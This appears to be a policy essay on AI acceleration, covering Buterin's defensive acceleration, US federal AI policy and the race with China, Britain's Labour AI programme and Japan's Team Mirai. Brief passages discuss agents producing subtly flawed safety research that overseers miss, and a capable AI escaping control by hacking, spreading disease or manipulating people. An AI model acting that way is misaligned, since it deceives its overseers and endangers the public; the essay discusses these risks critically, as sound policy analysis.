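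Tests already existed for all these failures, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that much safety research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. Agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then trust an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training. They expect safety may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment is slow. Their study suggests that *a* could be large for known, measurable failures, but it does not estimate *a* for the rest of safety research or compare *a* with *b*.

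### Objections

Many protective tools also help attackers. Whoever first runs an AI that finds flaws in software can use it to repair them or exploit them. Funders can reduce the problem by giving the software's owners early access to the AI, though this fails if the owners are slow to make repairs. The same problem arises in biology, where Buterin himself notes that Covid may have come from government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous. A cautious funder would therefore start with tools that are of little use to an attacker, such as air filters, but equivalents are harder to find in AI.

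Safety research can also speed up capabilities, as it did when OpenAI and DeepMind's work on learning from human judgements helped make chatbots profitable. Chen and colleagues' agents could presumably optimise for a hacking benchmark instead of an honesty one, and Anthropic has published the software that runs them. Companies will usually pay for safety work that improves their products, so one answer is to direct public money to work they have little commercial reason to do, such as estimating the risk of rare but disastrous behaviour.

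Governments may also back the wrong technologies. Buterin shares this worry and has promoted quadratic funding, in which donors' choices determine how a central fund is divided. In the basic version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred $1 donations receives $10,000, while one with a single $100 donation receives only $100. This favours broad support over wealth, but Buterin concedes that critics who call it a popularity contest have a point. Pandemic defences would do badly in such a contest, because few people notice them when they work. For clean air, a government could set a standard for public buildings and let suppliers compete to meet it, rather than choosing a technology itself.

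The most serious objection is that no defence would stop a highly capable AI that escaped human control. Buterin replies that such a system would have to hack computers, spread a disease or manipulate people, so stronger defences would block its routes to power. That is persuasive for systems only somewhat more capable than today's, but a far more capable one might find a route nobody had thought of, and the defenders would have to block every route. Buterin's comparison with smog and the ozone layer doesn't help here, because people survived that damage and had decades to repair it. In the long run he hopes people will keep up by connecting their brains to AI, which is much more speculative than filters or secure phones. Defensive acceleration therefore adds to the case for being able to stop frontier training but does not replace it.

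### Defence and ownership

Techno-progressives would support many of the same projects, but they care most about who owns a technology and who benefits from it, while Buterin cares most about who can harm or dominate whom. He wants to spread power through open-source tools that people can use without trusting a company or a state. He has little patience with a future that is much like today "but with less greed and more public healthcare".

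The two approaches can therefore conflict. Giving everyone free access to an AI that could design viruses would satisfy a demand for wide distribution but make defence harder. A privately owned vaccine factory might improve a country's defences while making its owners very rich. Air filtering serves both approaches, because filters protect a city best when its poorest schools have them too.

Buterin began d/acc as an essay, not a party programme. The closest comparison he makes with party politics is to Europe's Pirate Parties of the late 2000s, which also spoke of empowering people. The activity he describes is mostly research projects, conferences and grants. Private investors have joined in. 80,000 Hours advertised a programme in which the start-up investor Entrepreneur First pays founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies. Such programmes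 suit defences that customers will pay for, like security software, but are less suited to monitoring a city's sewage for new viruses, which has no obvious customer except the government.

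## The US federal programme to win the AI race

Unlike defensive acceleration, acceleration with few conditions has the support of a major party, the Republicans. It became US government policy when Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. His administration has since withdrawn federal rules on AI, sped up the construction of data centres and tried to override state AI laws. Its main justification is that America is in a race with China.

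### The party platforms of 2024

The Republican Party (2024) gave AI two sentences in its July platform. Republicans promised to repeal Joe Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". They did not mention research funding or data centres. Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government but gave officials no power to block a model.

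The Democratic Party adopted a much longer passage in August, promising to invest in the AI Safety Institute, which Biden had created to set standards for testing powerful models before release. Democrats also wanted to prioritise research that makes AI safer, and to give workers a voice in how employers use AI and a fair share of the gains. This is close to the techno-progressive bargain. But the institute could test a model only if its developer agreed, so Democrats weren't proposing to let it block a release either.

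Both parties wanted to stay ahead of China. At the Democratic convention, Kamala Harris promised that "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century", as GZERO Media reported.

Voters were more cautious about AI than the Republican platform. *US Election* (Miller and Iyer, 2024) describes a July 2024 poll of 1,161 voters in which 61% wanted more regulation of AI and 8% wanted less. Even among Republicans, 52% wanted more.

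### From the first order to the Genesis Mission

Three days after his inauguration, Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with this policy. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan. The order probably did little to speed up research, because Biden had required companies to report their tests but not to wait for approval.

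In February, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he was there to discuss opportunity, not safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and finding a "pro-worker" path to growth. He said the future would be won "by building", starting with power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) notes his caveat that not all safety concerns "go out the window". Adamson and Madhani (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European regulators. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

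The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The law firm Katten counted more than 90 measures, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

Most of the innovation measures concern adoption. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, identifies the bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption" of AI, particularly in large organisations, and not necessarily a lack of models. It proposes "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test AI tools under a regulator's supervision, and national standards for AI in fields such as healthcare and farming. It also calls for agencies to repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI.

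For researchers, the plan would extend the National Science Foundation's pilot programme for sharing computing power. It would also encourage a market where universities and start-ups could buy computing time without long contracts, and fund automated laboratories and scientific datasets. The plan includes no cost estimates for these measures. Two months earlier, the administration had proposed cutting the foundation's total budget by more than half while protecting its AI research. Congress later preserved most of the foundation's funding.

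The infrastructure measures would exempt data centres from some environmental reviews, open federal land to them and expand the electricity grid. These address the shortages that hold back the largest companies most. The diplomatic measures promote sales of American chips and models to allies and aim to keep advanced chips from adversaries.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission. He ordered the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and robotic equipment into one platform where AI agents could help run experiments. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Trump gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. The mission is the programme's most direct attempt to speed up research, but it mainly covers research that uses AI, for example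 on fusion or new materials, and not research on frontier models.

| Measure | Main lever | What it mostly speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 order | Lighter regulation | Release and adoption |
| Vance's speech | Pressure on foreign regulators | Adoption abroad |
| Action Plan: innovation | Lighter regulation, public computing power, grants | Adoption, some research |
| Action Plan: infrastructure | Permits and electricity | Construction |
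| Action Plan: diplomacy and security | Export promotion and export controls | Adoption by allies (controls slow rivals) |
| Genesis Mission | Public computing power and data | Science that uses AI |
| December 2025 order | Pre-emption of state laws | Release and adoption |

The programme's effect is hard to see in the capabilities of frontier models. Epoch AI's index has risen at a fairly steady pace since September 2024, four months before Trump took office. Faster permits may have prevented electricity shortages from slowing progress, or their effect may come later, since data centres take years to build. The $100,000 visa fee of September 2025 worked against the programme's aim.

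### Safety in the Action Plan

Officials concede in the plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. They give the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, a programme on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a particular output), control and resistance to attack. They also want new facilities for testing AI in realistic settings, and meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers compare ways of evaluating models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would check frontier models for national security risks. Federally funded laboratories could buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their customers.

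These measures could reduce some risks, and DNA screening is a defence Buterin might have chosen himself. But the plan sets no budget for safety research and doesn't require that research to keep pace with capabilities. None of the measures could delay or stop a release, so the plan amounts to unconditional acceleration. It offers workers retraining and labour-market studies, but no share of the profits.

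### The argument for racing

Trump's officials frame AI dominance as a foundation of national security in a race with China (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). They argue that China will build powerful AI whatever America does, and that the leading country will gain military and economic power and set the standards others have to follow. On this view, slowing down is the riskier choice because the dangerous systems would still arrive, but under the control of an authoritarian government.

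The claim that China will keep going is well supported. China's best model in July 2026 was four or five months behind America's, after almost four years of chip controls. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag since 2023 at about seven months, so eighteen months of the federal programme had not visibly widened America's lead. However, this comparison covers only released models, and American companies use stronger ones internally.

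It is less clear what the leader wins. A lead of a few months would have a permanent effect only if the leader could use it to do something the follower could never undo. The most likely example is AI that improves itself so quickly that the gap keeps growing. But that would also be the most dangerous stage of development, when the leader would most need time to check its systems. Otherwise, China will reach each level a few months later and most of America's advantage will be temporary, so a short slowdown would do little harm. The argument therefore supports having a lead, but not going as fast as possible. Dario Amodei accepts much of the argument and wants to use part of the lead to work on safety.

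The Action Plan recognises that open models, which anyone can download and modify, could become global standards in business and research. A country could lead on benchmarks and still lose users and influence over standards to a rival that gives its models away. The plan therefore encourages American companies to release open models, but Chinese laboratories can download them too, which helps them catch up.

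### Selling chips to the rival

In December 2025, five months after proposing to deny advanced chips to adversaries, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May officials had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

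If all 880,000 were H200s running at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of computing that a current bill in Congress uses to define a frontier model, in a little over three days. In practice, many companies would have divided the chips and used a large share to serve customers, but the chips would still have added substantially to China's supply.

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies that depend on American chips will have less reason to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, and that the revenue pays for American research. This is a reasonable case for protecting Nvidia's market share, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that a few months' lead in AI will decide which country dominates the century.

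The approvals have had little effect so far. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House support adding stricter chip limits to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed by 4 December.

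### Talking to the rival

America and China are also discussing the risks. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a channel for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks also aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

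Bessent later said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government put this in writing. The two governments have not announced any limit on the pace of AI development. The talks are modest evidence that China's behaviour depends partly on America's, but they don't show that China would slow down. The race argument leaves out this dependence.

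### How racing raises the risk

Critics reply that if each country races because the other might, both become less safe. This can happen even when each government chooses sensibly. Suppose the two countries share a future worth 100 points if they avoid a catastrophe, and nothing if they don't. If both hold back, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and they split the points equally. If only one races, the risk is 10% and the racer gets 70 of the 100 points. If both race, the risk is 20% and they again split the points equally. Each country's expected points are then as follows.

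| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 49, China 49 | US 27, China 63 |
| **US races** | US 63, China 27 | US 40, China 40 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 63 points by racing and 49 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 40 points by racing and 27 by holding back. It therefore does better by racing in either case. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 40 points each, although they would each get 49 if both held back. AI companies describe the same prisoner's dilemma among themselves. In this example, holding back alone is a mistake, as supporters of the race argue, but both countries are worse off when they race, as critics argue.

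The numbers are invented, and different ones can change the game. Suppose a lone racer gets only 55 points and raises the risk to 15%. Racing alone then yields about 47 points, less than the 49 from mutual restraint, while holding back alone yields about 38, less than the 40 from racing together. Each country now wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do so. Inspections and honest talks might then be enough to keep both sides to an agreement, whereas in the first version the countries would also need a way to punish cheating, such as resuming the race as soon as they detected it.

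Which version is closer to reality depends on how much the leader gains and how much danger a single racer can create. Governments that expect the leader to take everything will race even when the risk is high. A government that promises to race whatever happens takes away its rival's best reason for holding back.

### The fight over pre-emption

The administration has been less successful at overriding the states. In May 2025 the Republican majority in the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting a federal standard to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

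Trump then tried to do much the same by executive order. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on 11 December, he accused Biden of trying to "paralyze this industry". He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some of the money left over in a federal broadband programme.

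An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so companies must keep obeying the law until Congress or a court overrides it. This is the main objection of Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC. But states may back down before a court decides. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based on notifying people. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's politicians had been trying to revise the act since they passed it in 2024.

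In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this.

Congress has moved towards a compromise but has not passed one. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal programmes into law. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

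Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act in July. It would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits, but only if they train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. In return, states could not impose new risk transparency, audit or incident reporting duties on AI developers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The administration's own measures do not include this power.

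On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the bill's pre-emption with a federal minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Obernolte has not yet agreed, and Politico reports that she may proceed without him. By 4 December Congress had passed no general law overriding state AI rules, and Democrats will control both chambers from January.

### What a single rulebook would change

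CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumed rather than measured, so the estimate mainly reflects its expectations about adoption. CCIA counts 131 AI laws passed by the states in 2025, but most AI companies have to comply with only some of them.

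The group's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better case by pointing to specific conflicts. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Schruers's example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. A small company may leave a state with rules like these. Butler proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would remove many of the differences between states without weakening the rules.

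The case for a single national rulebook is weaker for frontier safety, because only a few very large companies train frontier models and they can afford to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. He opposes even a temporary ban on new state rules, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The growth in METR's time horizons supports his point.

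### Republicans who disagreed

Many other Republicans shared Fiefia's opposition to pre-emption. Seventeen Republican governors had asked congressional leaders to drop the ten-year moratorium, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the amendment that removed it. Many of these Republicans cared about states' rights, and Blackburn also wanted to protect children and musicians. They could oppose pre-emption without wanting frontier research to slow down.

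Other Republicans wanted AI companies to pay for the harm they cause. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed letting people sue over break-ins by AI agents. In September 2026, Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia backed a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. The bill is more techno-progressive in form than the Action Plan because it attaches a condition about costs to faster construction, but it does not address catastrophic risk.

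Steve Bannon went furthest by signing the call to prohibit superintelligence. His position was unusual among prominent Republicans, but it showed that someone could support Trump without supporting acceleration.

### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

Trump rejected Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down. Axios reported that he thinks the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. VOA reports that he has also opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. In November he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

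On 29 September, three days after ruling out brakes on AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Forbes reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding". In October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

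An outside auditor could find a problem that a company had missed or ignored, but under the accord the company would still decide whether to delay a model while its competitors carried on. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary make that decision, but only in an emergency, and the secretary serves a president who has promised not to slow AI down.

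## The British Labour Party's AI programme

In 2024, Britain's Labour Party promised both parts of the techno-progressive bargain, which are support for AI and binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. It then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, enough to pass almost any law it wanted. By December 2026 it had carried out most of its plan for growth but had not introduced a bill on frontier AI.

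### The promises of 2024

In its manifesto, Labour promised to make AI safe by introducing "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly. It also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. To promote growth, Labour wanted an industrial strategy that "supports the development of the Artificial Intelligence (AI) sector" and "removes planning barriers to new datacentres". The party promised a National Data Library to help research and public services while "ensuring all of the public benefit". A new Regulatory Innovation Office would help regulators update their rules and approve products faster.

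The manifesto doesn't explain what the binding regulation would require, but Peter Kyle, then Labour's science spokesman, had said that companies would have to tell the government before training models above a certain capability, test them under independent oversight and protect them against theft. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* adds that Labour planned to turn the industry's voluntary safety commitments into law and make developers release their safety data. Labour did not say whether a regulator could block a model that failed its tests. Even so, compulsory testing would have gone further than the US Democrats' platform of that summer, which relied on developers to volunteer.

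### Clifford's plan for growth

Once in office, Kyle asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the government's agency for high-risk research, to write a plan. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* appeared on 13 January 2025, and ministers accepted all 50 of its recommendations. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the plan's first guiding principle is that Britain should be "on the side of innovators" in everything it does.

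Clifford recommended expanding public computing power for research at least twentyfold by 2030. He also proposed AI growth zones, where data centres would get planning consent and electricity faster. He wanted the government to open at least five valuable public datasets to researchers and companies, and to relax copyright law so that developers could train models in Britain as easily as in the EU. For public services, he suggested a method that TechRepublic's *UK’s New AI Action Plan* describes as "Scan, Pilot, Scale", in which officials look for promising uses, try them out, and spread the ones that work.

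The economic case depends on AI adoption raising productivity. British output per hour has grown by only about half a per cent a year since the 2008 financial crisis, which has held down wages and tax revenue. At the launch, ministers cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. At that rate, output would be about 16% higher after ten years than otherwise (1.015¹⁰ ≈ 1.16). Britain produces about £3 trillion a year and collects roughly 35% of it in tax, so the government would then have nearly £170 billion more to spend each year. This is the most optimistic case, and some of the money would go on higher pay, because hospitals and schools compete with private employers for staff.

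AI is also supposed to improve public services directly by saving staff time. The NHS treats patients free of charge, so its gains from AI reach people who couldn't pay for them. This gives Labour a way to spread the benefits of AI without a dividend or a basic income.

### What the government had delivered

By January 2026 the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 recommendations. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded this result "a solid C", or perhaps a B minus. *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress summary from the technology ministry, DSIT, gives the main figures.

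| Aim | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public computing power | Up from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs in a year; the target is 420 by 2030 |
| AI growth zones | Five: Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire |
| Investment | £68 billion pledged since January 2025 |

An exaFLOP here means a billion billion calculations a second. Nearly all the increase came from one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Reaching 420 exaFLOPs would take about 109,000 chips of the same kind, fewer than the 150,000 the United States approved for the Chinese company Tencent alone. Meeting the target would help university researchers a great deal, but it would not let Britain compete with the largest companies. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, accepted this. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* quotes her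 as saying that Britain should not "try to outrun the US or China" on data centres. She wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

The investment figure is a total of promises, and companies can cancel a data centre before building it. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* reports that Britain's leading AI firms had raised more than £20 billion in private capital. But investors were putting money into AI in many countries, so the plan can't be credited with all of it.

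There is less evidence that adoption has improved services. Lewis Silkin's best example is that AI now helps with a third of the NHS's chest X-rays. A patient benefits only if the AI finds a disease sooner and a hospital can then treat it, so treatment can be a bottleneck like the one Demirer and colleagues found in software. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, the business professor Feng Li called the official anniversary messages a "predictable flurry of reassurance" and asked whether Britain was any closer to tangible economic gains.

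Results are clearer in computer security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that by October 2026 a central monitoring service had helped cut the time officials took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Officials had also used frontier AI in a series of exercises to find and repair more than 400 flaws in public computer systems. In November, attackers who probably also used AI still forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline.

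The government was slowest on regulation, where it had met only half of the plan's recommendations. But most of the regulation recommendations would have helped companies get products approved. MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) mentions money for regulators to improve their AI skills and a consultation on an "AI Growth Lab", where firms could test products under lighter rules. None of this work would have given developers of frontier models new safety duties.

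### From safety to security

Labour inherited its main safety body, the AI Safety Institute, from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which created it in November 2023 to test frontier models and study their dangers. On 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit, Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's statement.

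The timing suggests a concession to Washington, though the institute's work changed less than its name. It stopped working on some everyday harms but still works on catastrophic ones, including the loss of control over AI systems. It also kept its funding, and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its annual budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the institute employs over a hundred technical experts.

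The institute's main weakness is that it has no legal right to examine a model. In 2026 the Trump administration stopped American companies from giving foreign testers access to their frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By October the institute had resumed testing, starting with models that included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Without such a law, the developer decides whether to release a model even if the institute finds a serious danger in it.

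### The missing bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws, ministers said they would seek "appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models but listed no AI bill. In early 2025 the law firm Hogan Lovells still expected a narrow bill. That February, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year so that ministers could write a broader bill that also dealt with copyright.

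Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. His government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. This proposal is much broader than the manifesto's promise to regulate a few companies. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

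Ministers have given two reasons for not legislating. Narayan gave the first at Labour's conference in autumn 2026, where he claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that Britain lacks the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model in the country. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

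This argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese interviewed, said Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but would probably not commit a crime. A company can also train its model abroad and sell it in Britain. When Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Clifford's plan is also meant to lower the two barriers Narayan relied on, copyright and a shortage of computing power. And the claim that Britain lacks the means to build superintelligence leaves out Google DeepMind, which is based in London and can use Google's data centres elsewhere.

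Narayan was more open to legislation in his 12 October speech, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary". He promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that his measures would place no new duties on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

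Burnham gave the second reason on 30 November, the day after the AI Security Institute warned him by letter that AI might advance faster than people could control it. The institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries should first agree on common principles, which could then guide national laws. The Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The four principles are human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Burnham hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit he will host in November 2027. He has also created a Cabinet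 committee on AI, which he will chair.

Most frontier models come from America and China, so a British law can't stop anyone from training them, which is a good reason to seek an international agreement. But the G20 includes the United States, whose president rejects guardrails, and if Britain waits for unanimous agreement, any member can delay a British law. If METR's time horizons keep growing at their average rate since GPT-4, they will be about six times longer by the summit. Burnham admitted that governments might have to act sooner, but he set no date for a bill.

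### Why one half arrived first

American pressure is the best explanation for the delays of 2025. The Guardian reported it as the motive, and the renaming and the refusal to sign in Paris came in the same month. It explains less well why Burnham still would not commit to a bill in the autumn of 2026, when he called for the international guardrails that Trump had dismissed.

Labour's wish for growth had a similar effect to American pressure, and the two are hard to separate because Labour hoped that many of the companies it wanted to regulate would invest in Britain. A bill covering only a handful of developers would not have burdened the hospitals and small firms that were supposed to raise productivity by adopting AI. Ministers could therefore have passed it without giving up much of Clifford's plan, unless one of those developers had threatened to invest elsewhere.

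The copyright dispute delayed Labour's AI safety bill. In 2025 musicians and authors campaigned against a proposal to let developers train on published work unless its owners opted out, and the House of Lords repeatedly defeated the government over a related data bill. The manifesto's promise did not involve copyright, and ministers made a narrow safety bill harder to pass when they decided to combine it with such a bitter dispute.

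Drafting a frontier law is difficult because capability is hard to define and models change quickly, but other legislators have done it, and Labour could have borrowed from the EU's AI Act or California's frontier AI law. Enforcement would be a bigger problem for Britain, because a developer would lose less by withholding a model from Britain than from the whole EU.

Burnham took office with other priorities and, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. He now says he is extremely relieved that he did.

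### The other parties

Conservative governments preferred what they called a "pro-innovation approach", in which existing regulators applied general principles and developers made voluntary promises. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) recalls widespread rumours late in Sunak's time in office that he intended to legislate on frontier models after all. In their 2024 manifesto, the Conservatives promised more than £1.5 billion for large computing clusters, partly to support research into the safe use of AI, but they did not promise such a law.

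The Liberal Democrats, in *For a Fair Deal* (2024), proposed a "clear, workable and well-resourced cross-sectoral regulatory framework" that would encourage innovation and make AI in the public sector transparent and accountable. They were mainly concerned with privacy and bias, and did not single out the most powerful models.

In its manifesto of the same year, the Green Party called for a "precautionary regulatory approach" aligned with Europe's, and for fair access to any benefits from AI. It also wanted to protect artists' intellectual property and the rights of workers whose jobs AI changes. These policies cover the regulation and sharing of benefits that techno-progressives want, but the manifesto lacks their enthusiasm for faster AI development.

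Reform UK's 2024 programme, *Our Contract with You*, contained no policy on AI. The party promised to scrap thousands of laws inherited from the EU, which suggests it would regulate technology lightly, but it did not say whether it would make an exception for AI that could cause a catastrophe.

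## Team Mirai and Japan's pro-AI consensus

Labour at least promised to restrain the companies building frontier AI. In Japan, the governing party and one of its newest rivals, Team Mirai ("Team Future"), both want an "AI-driven state" and hardly argue about how fast to build it. The AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded Team Mirai in May 2025, and 3.8 million people voted for it nine months later.

### Twelve seats in nine months

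Anno, who was born in 1990, founded two AI start-ups and writes science fiction. In 2024 he ran for governor of Tokyo as an independent and came fifth, with 154,638 votes. In July 2025 his new party received 2.6% of the list vote for the upper house of parliament, which gave him a seat. In the lower-house election of 8 February 2026 the party received 3,813,749 list votes, or 6.66%, and won 11 of the 465 seats, more than the five it had aimed for.

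Japanese voters choose both a local candidate and a party list, which helps a new party whose supporters live far apart. Team Mirai won all its seats from the lists. The American Transhumanist Party, which never got onto a state's ballot, could not win seats in Congress this way.

Team Mirai could have won 13 lower-house seats, but two went to other parties because it had too few eligible candidates in the Kinki region, around Osaka. Days before the vote, it dropped its leading candidate there, a former sales manager at an AI company whose executives prosecutors had arrested for accounting fraud. The party said it had not known. Its remaining Kinki candidates had also run in local districts and received less than 10% of the vote, which barred them from taking list seats.

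### What the party would pay for

Team Mirai's *政策マニフェスト テーマ別解説版 経済財政編*, the economic chapter of its July 2025 manifesto, gives examples of what the party would spend each year.

| Purpose | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Lower social insurance premiums | ¥7 trillion |
| Tax cuts for parents and free childcare for under-threes | ¥3.5 trillion |
| Disability benefits, child support and care workers' pay | ¥580 billion |
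| Data centres | ¥300 billion |
| University grants | ¥200 billion |
| Retraining | ¥200 billion |

Data centres, universities and retraining together get ¥700 billion, or 6% of the total. The cut in the premiums that pay for pensions and healthcare is ten times as large. The party would borrow at first and expects growth, tax reform and spending cuts to cover the cost within about ten years. It accepts that it would have to borrow less if interest rates rose too far.

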